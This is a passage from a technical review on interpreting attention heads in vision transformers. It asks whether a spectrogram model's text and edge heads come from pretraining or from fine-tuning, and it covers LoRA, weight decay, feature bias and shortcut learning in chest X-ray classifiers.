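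Darcet and colleagues proposed adding empty tokens, called registers, during training so that the model would not need patches for storage. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers remove the bright spots from DINOv2-G's attention maps and slightly improve its accuracy, from 86.9 to 87.3 per cent. But registers mostly change where the storage happens. Fesser and colleagues found that the registers became sinks, most of which had short value vectors and a few of which were the broadcasting kind.

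Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that long vectors are only a symptom. They compared the final vector of each patch with that of the CLS token. The most similar patch lay on the main object in 42.7 per cent of images for an ordinary vision transformer, compared with 68.4 per cent for a ResNet, an older type of image model that relies on local filters. Adding registers did not improve the score, which was then 41.5 per cent. The score was also low from the start of training. They conclude that vision transformers use irrelevant background patches as shortcuts for representing the meaning of the whole image.

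The model Shi and colleagues tested needed the pixels of the object and could do without those of the background, so the "shortcut" does not seem to be recognising objects by their backgrounds. When they masked the patches most similar to the CLS token before giving the image to the model, accuracy did not fall, even with more than half the patches gone. Masking the least similar patches reduced accuracy by up to 60 per cent. It is more likely that attention copies information about the object into background patches, which makes them similar to the CLS token. In a smaller model, Shi and colleagues restricted attention to nearby patches, which should make such copying harder. The most similar patch then lay on the object in 59.8 per cent of images instead of 50.1 per cent, although classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent.

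Masking a patch in the input tests whether the model's predictions depend on what the patch depicts. The model can also store other information at that patch, and testing whether predictions depend on that information requires removing it. If blanking out a spectrogram's axis labels left the chirp predictions unchanged, a head that attended to those patches could still be reading important information stored there.

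Storage is probably not the main explanation for Bahador's heads, because they are all in the first four layers. In OpenCLIP's base model, which also has 12 layers, the outliers appear only at layer 6. Bahador's model may differ, but measuring the length of its patch vectors after each layer would show at which layer they appear.

In a language model, a head can attend to a word because of information that is not visible in the input. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *HeadVis*, which presents a tool from Anthropic for inspecting attention heads and applies it to the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The attention map did not show why. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name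 of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". The later head appeared to respond to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

### Jobs that a narrow dataset does not reveal

A narrow dataset can make many polysemantic heads look monosemantic. A head that responds to both printed text and dog fur will look like a text detector in a collection of spectrograms that contain text but no fur. The attention map may be correct that the head responds to text, but it doesn't show that the head responds to nothing else.

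In their 2024 survey of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues examined each head's ten most prominent components and found 14 candidates for monosemantic heads, whose components all seemed closely related. They point out that this method cannot prove a head monosemantic, because ten components are a small sample. It could also make a head look more varied than it is, if an observer fails to notice what its components have in common.

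Kissane and colleagues checked one of the polysemantic heads more directly. Head 2 of layer 10 seemed to repeat digits from earlier in a text, as in a series of captions numbered "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8", and to help complete the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. They created a separate set of texts for each task and removed each head in the layer in turn. Removing head 2 did the most damage on both tasks. Anyone who had tested it only on image captions would have called it a digit-copying head and had good experimental evidence for doing so.

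Luger and colleagues describe a similar case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a much newer model. Earlier work had identified a head that helped to measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at a broad range of text and found that the head also did two other things. The model splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second part to the first. The head also connected the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

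These could be three examples of one more general job. To check, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of tokens on which the head had the largest effect and plotted their queries, keys and outputs separately, along the directions in which each varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, so the head seems to process them differently too. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, although they use such plots to suggest hypotheses, not to prove them.

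Even a correct label can be too broad. The examples suggested that the head responded to every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor their analysis of individual examples had revealed this limit. A "text" head could similarly respond only to digits of a certain size, or only to dark characters on a white background.

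A broader dataset can also show that a head's apparently different jobs are related. Researchers had studied another head in a large language model because it picked out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. In HeadVis, none of the examples that most strongly activated the corresponding head were multiple-choice questions. They included dialogues and sentiment classification, but the head seemed to do much the same thing in all of them. It attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it to the output. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

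Luger and colleagues also examined which features the head treats as similar. The model represents "correct answer" and other kinds of relevant content with nearly unrelated vectors, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. By contrast, the closest matches for the line-width head's years behaviour were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they "aren't fully convinced". They had examined only a handful of examples this way, and their description was too vague to test against every input.

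A description as general as "copies relevant content" is useful if it predicts the head's behaviour on new inputs, but if it would fit almost anything the head does, it is little evidence that the head has a single function.

The number of examples matters too. If a head does a second job on one input in a thousand, someone who looks at 20 random inputs has a 98 per cent chance of missing it, and would need to look at about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But no number of inputs is enough if the dataset never includes the relevant feature, and all 100,000 of Bahador's images are spectrograms.

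A better test would use ordinary photographs, other kinds of charts and scanned documents as well as spectrograms. For each head, one could collect the inputs that produce its largest outputs, group them by what the head attends to and what it writes, and then check each group by varying one property at a time. Finding a second function would show that the head is not monosemantic, but it would not change what the head does with spectrograms. It might also help explain why a model that locates chirps has a text head, since the model was trained on other images before spectrograms.

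## Features carried over from pretraining

Bahador's model was pretrained on a large collection of images before it was fine-tuned on spectrograms, so some of the 13 heads may have acquired their behaviour in pretraining and kept it. A text head could easily arise this way, because ImageNet's categories include menus, book jackets and street signs, and detecting printed text would help to classify them. But this explanation also has to account for why fine-tuning on 80,000 spectrograms did not remove such a head or change its function.

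### Why training may leave an unused head alone

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. A head's weights affect the loss only through the vectors the head writes. If ℓ is the loss, w is any weight in the head's four matrices and o_i is the vector the head writes at position i, the chain rule gives

∂ℓ/∂w = Σ_i (∂ℓ/∂o_i) · (∂o_i/∂w)

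The gradient of the loss with respect to one of the head's weights is the product of the loss's sensitivity to the head's output and the output's sensitivity to that weight. If the loss does not depend on the output at any position in any training image, this gradient is always zero, so training neither sharpens the head's response to text nor removes it.

The first factor is rarely exactly zero at the start. Fine-tuning begins with a new output network that has not yet learned what to disregard, so information about text adds some noise to the predictions. Training can reduce this noise by weakening the head or by making later parts of the model less sensitive to what it writes. Suppose the model predicts a chirp's start time c as

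uc + wht

where t is a text feature unrelated to c, h is the strength with which the head writes that feature, and w is now the weight that later layers give it. If c and t are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the expected squared error is (1 − u)² + w²h². Gradient descent in small steps then lowers h at a rate proportional to w²h and w at a rate proportional to wh², which keeps h² − w² constant. If h starts at 1 and w at 0.1, w falls to zero while h only falls to √0.99, or about 0.995. The model stops using the text feature altogether, but the head loses just half a per cent of its strength.

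This result depends on later layers initially giving the feature little weight. If w also started at 1, h and w would shrink to zero together. The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, divides each gradient by a running average of its size, so a small but steady gradient can change a weight as fast as a large one. With Adam, h in the example would fall to roughly 0.9 by the time w reached zero.

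A head may also be useful only early in training. For instance, the model might first estimate a chirp's position roughly from the plot's frame, then learn a better method that does not need the frame. The head would have received a gradient during the first stage, so its final behaviour could partly come from fine-tuning even though the finished model no longer uses it.

Ordinary weight decay changes even a head with no gradient, because it pulls weights towards zero at every step. *Stable-LoRA* (2026) notes that it applies uniformly to all trainable parameters. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.01, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.999999. Fifteen passes through 80,000 images in batches of 32 take 37,500 steps, which would shrink the weight by about 4 per cent. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, which both shrink, so the scores would fall by about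 7 per cent. Attention would become slightly more even, but the same patches would still receive the most. With ten times as much decay, the scores would fall by more than half.

### What LoRA adds to the argument

These figures assume that training can change all of a head's weights. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix W and trains only the correction αLR. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) fill one of the thin matrices L and R with random numbers and the other with zeros, so the correction starts at zero and every head initially behaves exactly as it did after pretraining. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) argues that starting from zero also biases training towards small corrections.

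A single correction, R, covers the query matrix of a whole layer, but it can change one head's queries without changing another's. In the base-sized model, R has 768 columns, 64 for each of the 12 heads. The gradient for a head's columns depends only on how sensitive the loss is to that head's queries. If this sensitivity is zero, the columns stay at their starting value of zero and the head keeps its pretrained queries.

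Weight decay also works differently under LoRA, because it shrinks the correction and not the pretrained matrix. If a head acquired a correction early in fine-tuning and the model then stopped using it, decay would slowly return the head to its pretrained state. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) shows that when decay multiplies each thin matrix by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay, it multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)². With the figures above, this would undo only about 7 per cent of the correction over 37,500 steps, so decay may be far too weak to restore the pretrained behaviour.

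Freezing the keys is a stricter limit. Hu and colleagues corrected only queries and values in most of their experiments, as Bahador and Lankarany apparently did for the chirp model. The scores that patch i gives to patches j and m differ by

q_i · (k_j − k_m) / √d

so if two patches have the same key, no change to the query can make the head prefer one over the other. In layer 1, the keys come directly from the patch vectors. If the step that produces those vectors was also frozen, every spectrogram has the same layer 1 keys in the fine-tuned model as in the pretrained one. Whatever lets the first layer's text head separate text patches from the rest, whether their appearance or their position, was therefore already present in its keys. Fine-tuning could only have changed how the head's queries used the difference. The argument is weaker for later layers, because corrections in earlier layers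 alter the vectors from which they compute their keys.

Fine-tuning could also have strengthened a weak preference. In one layer of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 correction to the query matrix with the part of the pretrained matrix that lay along the same directions. The pretrained part had a size of 0.32, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along the matrix's strongest directions. The correction had a size of 6.91, more than 20 times that of the pretrained part, so it amplified directions that the pretrained matrix already contained but did not emphasise. With a rank-64 correction, the factor was less than 2. If something similar happened in the chirp model, a head that responded weakly to text could have come to respond strongly. This would have required the loss to be sensitive to the head's output at some point in training, because otherwise the head would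 have received no gradient.

### Visual features that exist before any specialised task

Inheritance is more plausible if pretrained models already contain heads and features like those Bahador describes. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave artificial images to a pretrained vision transformer that uses 32-by-32-pixel patches, then plotted each head's queries and keys together. One head arranged black-and-white patches by brightness, another arranged coloured patches by hue, and a third arranged striped patches by the spacing and angle of their stripes. In the first two heads, patches attended most to others of the same brightness or colour, wherever they were in the image.

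A colour bar is a colour gradient, so a hue head could respond to it even if the model had never seen a colour bar. Such a head should also respond to the same colours inside the spectrogram, which would distinguish it from a head that detects colour bars specifically. Yeh and colleagues do not state which layers contained the three heads, and they displayed only ten images at a time, so their findings are examples and do not show how common these heads are.

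In a much larger 2025 survey, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used auxiliary networks to break the vectors after each layer into simpler features. They labelled 200 features per layer in an ordinary vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2, about 6,600 in total. Early layers mostly had features for simple properties such as colours and lines, while later layers had more features for whole objects and their parts.

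Several of the early features closely resemble Bahador's descriptions. One in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when they are well aligned with the patch grid. Others respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole image. These features belong to the vectors that all parts of a layer share, so they do not show that any one head detects corners. But a head reads those vectors, and it could attend to corners if its keys picked out the corner feature. A text head may not need much more, because small print is a dense pattern of short, high-contrast lines.

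The simple features also form early in pretraining. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from different stages of a large OpenCLIP model's training on striped patterns at 36 angles. They measured how many neurons responded selectively to a particular angle and compared the results with an untrained model. The early layers developed this selectivity very early in training, while deeper layers gradually lost it. A model fine-tuned on spectrograms would therefore start with features suited to the straight lines of a plot's frame and axes, even if its new task did not need them.

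### How far fine-tuning moves attention

Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, fine-tuned a 12-layer CLIP model 80 times, on satellite images or photographs of pets. Half the runs trained the whole image model and half used rank-8 LoRA, both at the same four learning rates. Xia measured the entropy of the CLS token's attention over the image patches, which is higher when attention is spread more evenly. Full fine-tuning at a high learning rate changed the later layers most. On the pet photographs at the highest learning rate, entropy in the last layer fell by 20.3 per cent with full fine-tuning and 11.5 per cent with LoRA.

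LoRA also preserved more of the model's other abilities than full fine-tuning did. The pretrained model correctly classified 60.2 per cent of images in CIFAR-100, a set of small general photographs, without training on them. After training on satellite images, the average was 45.1 per cent with LoRA and 11.3 per cent with full fine-tuning. This fits the idea that LoRA leaves many pretrained features in place, but the measurements do not show which ones. Entropy is a particularly poor guide to what an individual head detects, because a head that moved all its attention from a dog's ear to a date stamp would have the same entropy before and after.

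Attention maps of models for brain recordings show a similar difference between early and late layers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares pretrained and fine-tuned versions of two such transformers on several tasks. The pretrained and fine-tuned versions had nearly identical maps in early layers, but the depth at which the maps began to differ depended on the task. In one model, REVE, they diverged at layer 6 for a task involving imagined movements but did not diverge consistently until layer 16 for another movement task. These maps show whole layers, so changes in individual heads could cancel out.

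The most detailed measurements of individual heads come from a language model. In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied a model that ranks documents by how well they answer a search query. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They ran 1,000 matching queries and documents through it with and without its LoRA corrections and recorded how each head's attention changed. They left out attention to the first token, which was an attention sink.

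LoRA increased attention from documents to queries in layers 8 to 22. It generally increased attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19 and decreased it after that, although heads within the same layer differed greatly. Attention between identical words mostly decreased from layer 11 onwards. Because LoRA changed attention substantially in the middle of the network, its use in the chirp model is not enough to show that a particular head stayed the same.

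Perlman and colleagues then tested which changes mattered by returning parts of the attention weights to their pretrained values. Keeping the attention changes in only six neighbouring layers, within the range 10 to 18, recovered more than half the improvement from fine-tuning. But the changes to the feed-forward networks remained in every layer and may account for some of that recovery. Restoring a head's pretrained weights tests whether changing that head in fine-tuning helped the model, while removing the head tests whether the model needs it. The model could therefore need a head that fine-tuning left unchanged, even though restoring that head's weights would have no effect.

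### Inherited heads need not be early

All 13 of Bahador's heads are in the first four layers, which fits with general features usually appearing in early layers and specialised ones later. But depth alone is weak evidence that the heads' features were inherited from pretraining. When Mohan and colleagues compared models pretrained in different ways, most represented the angles of stripes best before the last layers. In AIMv2, this representation had broken down a tenth of the way through the network. In MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, it was still getting stronger in the final layer. A model fine-tuned from MAE could therefore inherit simple visual features at any depth.

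Inherited heads can also occur deep in an ordinary vision transformer. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in layer 8 that attended to the annotated corner of chest X-rays about as often before the model had trained on any X-rays as it did afterwards.

Early layers can change in fine-tuning too. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports that further training increased attention to the image in the first eight of a model's 28 layers. The largest increase was 10.2 per cent, at layer 6. That training taught the model to reason about images, which may rely more on its early layers than locating a chirp does.

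Heads in the early layers can also be important, as the macaw experiment by Li and colleagues showed. Mohan and colleagues provide further evidence from fine-tuning models with LoRA on nine visual tasks, including depth estimation and edge detection. They trained only the layers from a chosen point onwards and varied that point. For two DINOv3 models, average performance was best when the first quarter of the network stayed frozen. They suggest that training those layers can damage simple features the tasks need. They infer this from performance, but if they are right, fine-tuning can alter early features and the model's output depends on them.

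A head may keep its pretrained weights because the new task doesn't use it, or because it already does what the task requires. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer model that first learned facts about various subjects, then learned to infer from examples which kind of fact to give. Fine-tuning greatly changed the head that had represented the kind of fact, but hardly changed the heads that stored information about the subjects, which the new task still required.

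### Comparing the same head before and after

The most direct way to test whether a head's features carried over from pretraining is to compare the head before and after fine-tuning, which Bahador's study does not do. LoRA makes this comparison easier because subtracting the correction it adds to a matrix recovers the original, as Hu and colleagues point out. If Bahador's released model stores these corrections separately, researchers could switch them off without first identifying the pretrained weights.

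*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) notes that a correction to the values alone would not show in the attention map, so researchers should compare what each head writes as well as where it attends.

A second comparison would use a model with the same architecture, trained on spectrograms starting from random weights. This model would have no pretrained features, so any text heads in it must come from training on spectrograms. Together, the two comparisons have four possible results for a text head.

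| Before fine-tuning | Model trained from scratch | Likely origin of the text head |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to text | Has no text head | Pretraining |
| Attends to text | Has a text head | Pretraining, though spectrograms alone can also produce one |
| Does not attend to text | Has a text head | Fine-tuning on spectrograms |
| Does not attend to text | Has no text head | Fine-tuning that built on pretrained features |

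The model trained from scratch would not have a head corresponding to head 1 of layer 1, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers would have to search all 144 heads for one that attends to text, and some might do so slightly by chance. To account for this, they should measure the same heads before training and repeat the experiment from several random starting points. The model would also need to locate chirps about as accurately as the fine-tuned one. Otherwise, the lack of a text head might only mean that the model had not learned enough.

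## What regularities in the dataset contribute

A model trained on spectrograms alone might also develop text or edge heads, depending on how the text and edges vary across the dataset. Some features are constant across images, as the plot's frame may be in Bahador's figures. Others vary but are unrelated to the label, such as the amount of noise, which Bahador and Lankarany chose at random for each spectrogram. A feature can also be correlated with the label and so become a shortcut, as a title would if it included the chirp's start time.

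### Constant features

A constant feature cannot help a model tell one image from another, but training has little reason to remove it. In the earlier example, a model predicted a chirp's start time c as uc + wht, where t was a text feature that varied from image to image. Suppose instead that the text is always the same, so that t is always 1, and that the model can also add a constant b to every prediction. It now predicts

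uc + wh + b

and its expected squared error is (1 − u)² + (wh + b)². Training can eliminate the second term by making b equal to −wh, which requires neither a weaker head nor later layers that disregard it. If h starts at 1, w at 0.1 and b at 0, gradient descent in small steps ends with w near 0.05 and b near −0.05, while h falls by only 0.4 per cent. When the text varied, w fell to zero, because no constant can cancel a signal that changes.

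The finished model in this example adds the text head's contribution to every prediction and then subtracts the same amount. Setting the head's output to zero would shift every prediction by 0.05 standard deviations, even though the head provides no information about the chirp. Replacing the output with its average would not change the predictions.

The cancellation would be less exact in a real head. Constant text has the same key and value vectors in layer 1 for every image, but the attention it receives also depends on the other patches. If a bright chirp patch receives more attention, the text receives less and the head's output changes. A head that mostly attends to constant text can therefore pass on a little information about the rest of the image.

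Constant axis labels could explain how a text head from pretraining survived, but training on them is unlikely to produce such a head, except perhaps as an attention sink.

### Varying features that do not help

A network can perform well without discarding a feature that varies in the dataset but is unrelated to the label. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for two-layer linear networks by deriving every solution that reaches the lowest possible training error. In many of these solutions, the hidden layer carries irrelevant information, which the output weights cancel.

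For example, let c be the quantity to predict and t an unrelated feature, both with mean zero and variance one. A network could hold c + t in one hidden unit and t in another, then subtract the second from the first to get c. A simpler network could hold c in one unit and leave the other at zero. The two networks make identical predictions on all inputs, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them.

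The two networks do differ in how they respond to small random changes in their weights. Adding noise of variance σ² to the output weights gives an expected squared error of 3σ² for the first network and σ² for the second. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that robustness to weight noise favours solutions without irrelevant information, whereas robustness to input noise does not. Solutions with the smallest possible weights also exclude irrelevant information.

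Weight decay should help remove irrelevant features during ordinary training, but with LoRA it has almost no effect on features already in the frozen pretrained matrices.

Braun and colleagues also altered a trained nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activity on 1,024 training images until a plot of it resembled two elephants, and the network still classified every training image as before. This shows how much the hidden activity can vary, but not which solutions training usually finds.

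### What trained networks keep

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested this with two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, which process images with local filters. Hermann and Lampinen made 100,000 pictures of single objects in every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each network learned to name one of these features from 3,430 pictures in which the other two were unrelated to the answer. A second set of 3,250 pictures showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, and the networks learned to name either the large or the small letter.

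Hermann and Lampinen then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers to recover each feature from the upper layers. They did the same with untrained networks, whose weights were still random. The classifiers recovered colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet, and identified the large and small letters more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. With the untrained ResNet-50, they identified the letters about 25 per cent of the time.

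Training made the target feature easier to recover, unless the classifier was already perfect. It made the other features harder to recover than in the untrained network but did not erase them, since the classifiers still did better than chance. In another experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs, 16 of which could be made useless for predicting the label. A classifier could still recover the value of a single useless input about 80 per cent of the time.

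These results suggest that if the axis text varies between spectrograms, fine-tuning should weaken but not remove the model's information about it. They also show why finding such information in the fine-tuned model is weak evidence that training put it there. But Hermann and Lampinen trained their networks from scratch and examined whole layers, so the results do not show what happens to a particular head in a pretrained transformer.

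There is some evidence that vision transformers also keep information that no longer dominates their representations. Mohan and colleagues recovered the angle of striped patterns almost perfectly from every layer they examined, including layers in which the angle had little influence on which images the model represented as similar.

### Why a prominent feature may matter little

A text head may stand out because text is easy to represent. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several features separately, so each mattered equally to the task. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one binary input and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs.

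Lampinen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained more than 50 per cent and the hard one about 5 per cent. Part of this gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in several different ways, which spreads the signal over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared.

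Features that were present in half the training examples also explained more variance than equally difficult ones present in a tenth. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common features receive more training updates, but some of this difference is arithmetic. If a feature occurs in a share p of the examples and changes the hidden activity by a vector d, it contributes a variance of

p(1 − p)‖d‖²

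The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one, so the rare feature would explain only 36 per cent as much variance even if d were equally long. The factor is zero for a feature in every image, so this measure would miss constant axis text however strongly the model represented it.

Networks do not always represent simple features most strongly. In pictures of single objects, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. Convolutional networks without ResNet's shortcut connections between layers represented colour more strongly. A vision transformer therefore may not represent the simplest parts of a spectrogram most strongly.

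The differences in variance can mislead researchers trying to work out what a network does. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, plotted the hidden activity along the two directions in which it varied most. The points clustered clearly by the easy feature, while the hard feature had no visible effect. Most individual units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one. Someone who labelled each unit by its strongest response would therefore overlook much of what the network computes.

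The same mistake is possible with attention heads. A head that Bahador labelled as a text or corner detector could also carry a weaker signal about the chirp, which later layers might use. In the 2024 experiments, reversing the network's answer took a smaller change to the hidden activity for the hard feature than for the easy one, so a weak signal can be just as important to the output. Breaking a layer's activity into simpler features does not necessarily avoid the problem. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the auxiliary networks used for this are also biased towards high-variance features, because they are trained to minimise the squared error of their reconstructions.

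### When a plot frame becomes relevant

The seven edge and corner heads would be useful if the plot's position varied between images, and a numerical example shows how much they could help. Suppose the frame runs from pixel 32 to pixel 208 across the image, and the chirp starts at pixel 120. If x is the position of the chirp's start, a the left edge of the frame and b the right edge, the relative start time is

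(x − a) / (b − a) = (120 − 32) / 176 = 0.5

On a 60-second axis, the chirp starts at 30 seconds.

If the whole plot shifts 16 pixels to the right, the width of one patch, the frame runs from pixel 48 to pixel 224 and the chirp starts at pixel 136. A model that locates the frame calculates (136 − 48) / 176 and still gets 0.5. A model that has learned to use absolute position calculates (136 − 32) / 176 and gets 0.59, or about 35.5 seconds.

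With a fixed layout, the two methods always agree, because 32 and 176 never change and the model can store them in its weights. A model could still use the frame, but absolute position seems more likely, because a patch's vector includes its position from the start, whereas finding the frame requires an extra step. When two features predicted the label equally well, Hermann and Lampinen's networks mainly learned the one that was easier to recover from the network before training.

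A varying layout makes absolute position less accurate, though perhaps not by much. Suppose the left edge moves at random by up to 16 pixels in either direction, the plot keeps its width, and start times are spread evenly along the axis. The best linear rule based on absolute position alone then leaves

32² / (32² + 176²) = 3.2 per cent

of the variance in start times unexplained. By coincidence, this is also the share that Bahador and Lankarany's model left unexplained. Its accuracy therefore does not rule out that the layout varied slightly and the model made no use of the frame. Even if the left edge could be anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 48, which is all the room the image allows, the share would rise only to 6.9 per cent. Edge heads would be necessary for the most accurate predictions, but a model without them could still do fairly well.

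Changing the scale of the axis has a much larger effect. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, two models that answer questions about images. They drew bar charts in groups of four, combining two bar heights with two vertical scales. One scale was double the other, so a bar of the same height stood for twice the number on the larger scale.

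While a model processed one chart, Niu and colleagues replaced only the vectors for that chart's vertical axis with those from the chart with the other scale. The model then favoured the other chart's answer in 99.4 per cent of 500 groups for Qwen and in all 500 for InternVL. By contrast, changing parts of a chart that were irrelevant to the question almost never affected whether the models answered correctly.

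Niu and colleagues ran this test only on groups in which both models had read all four charts correctly, so it shows how the models succeed but doesn't measure how often. The layout was fixed, so the test covers only the numbers on the axis, not the position of the frame. It still shows that axis text can be essential when the scale varies.

### Which changes to the spectrograms would help

Altering the spectrograms would show which of these methods the chirp model uses. For a chirp that starts at 30 seconds, the three methods should give the following answers.

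| Change to the image | Absolute position | Position within the frame | Numbers on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole plot 16 pixels right | 35.5 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Halve the numbers on the time axis | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Scramble the numbers on the time axis | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Unreliable |
| Remove the frame and axes | 30 seconds | Unreliable | Unreliable |

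Removing the axes is the least informative of these changes. The edge of the coloured area would still show where the plot begins unless the margin matched the spectrogram's background. The model might also make mistakes because it had never seen such an image. In the networks that Braun and colleagues analysed, reaching the lowest training error did not constrain how a network responded to inputs unlike any in its training data. A large error on images without axes would therefore not prove that the model had relied on the axes.

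Shifting the plot and halving the numbers are better tests because we can predict the particular wrong answer each might cause. If the model's predictions moved later by about 9 per cent of the axis on thousands of shifted images, unfamiliarity alone would be unlikely to explain it. Scrambling the numbers can show that they matter, but halving them also tests whether the model uses them as a scale.

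These tests concern what the finished model uses. To find out whether the dataset shaped the heads, researchers would have to fine-tune the same pretrained model on different versions of the spectrograms. One version could omit the axes, another could use the same axes in every image, and a third could vary the plot's position and time scale. They could then show all three models the same labelled figures and compare the heads.

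If the text and edge heads looked the same across all three models, the regularities in the spectrograms would have contributed little to them. If the heads became more selective only when the layout and scale varied, fine-tuning would have adapted them to a task that required them. If they were more selective with fixed axes than with no axes, even constant features would have had some effect, perhaps by providing an attention sink.

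## Shortcut learning and an annotation-reading head in chest X-ray models

A model has little to gain from developing a text head when the axis text is constant or unrelated to the chirp. If the text predicts the label, a text head can improve the model's score. Text could easily predict the label in chest X-rays, because hospitals stamp letters, codes and patient details in the corners of the images, and some hospitals see far more disease than others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi described a vision transformer head that attends to these annotations and argued that it is part of a hidden shortcut. Their study includes several experiments that Bahador's lacks, but these do not establish that the model uses the annotations to make a diagnosis.

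### What makes a feature a shortcut

A feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data, the model's output depends on it, and the model performs worse when the feature and the label no longer go together. Each condition needs its own test, because a feature can meet one without meeting the others.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but could only guess when location no longer predicted the shape, because it had relied on location. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels was another shortcut that would have worked on the training images.

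Researchers can check whether a feature predicts the label without examining the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that detect a single property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate COVID-19 patients from other patients, that property is a possible shortcut. The classifiers could do this in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. An equivalent test for annotations would be to train a classifier on only the corners of the images.

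To find out whether a model's output depends on the feature, one has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Testing the last condition requires images in which the feature and the label are unrelated. Researchers often use images from another hospital, but the feature and the label may be linked there too.

### Hospital markers in earlier models

Two older studies show what good evidence for a shortcut looks like. Both used convolutional networks, which have no attention heads, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

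Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2 per cent were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

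To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, Zech and colleagues built training sets that varied only in how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When 5 per cent of patients from each source had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those sources and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from them and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

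It is weaker evidence about text. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The markers that label a patient's left or right side were particularly influential, but most other regions of an image also revealed where it came from.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested the effect of the markers directly. They trained networks on COVID-19 images from an online collection and negative images from the NIH, which had different-looking markers. They then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had a larger effect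 than the markers on the positive image, and only four did on the negative image.

This experiment used only one pair of images, but it tested the important question of whether changing the marker changes the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues also found that their networks relied on how patients were positioned, and that positioning differed between positive and negative images in a second dataset too. A model can therefore do well at a new hospital partly because the same shortcut works there.

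### A head that attends to the corner

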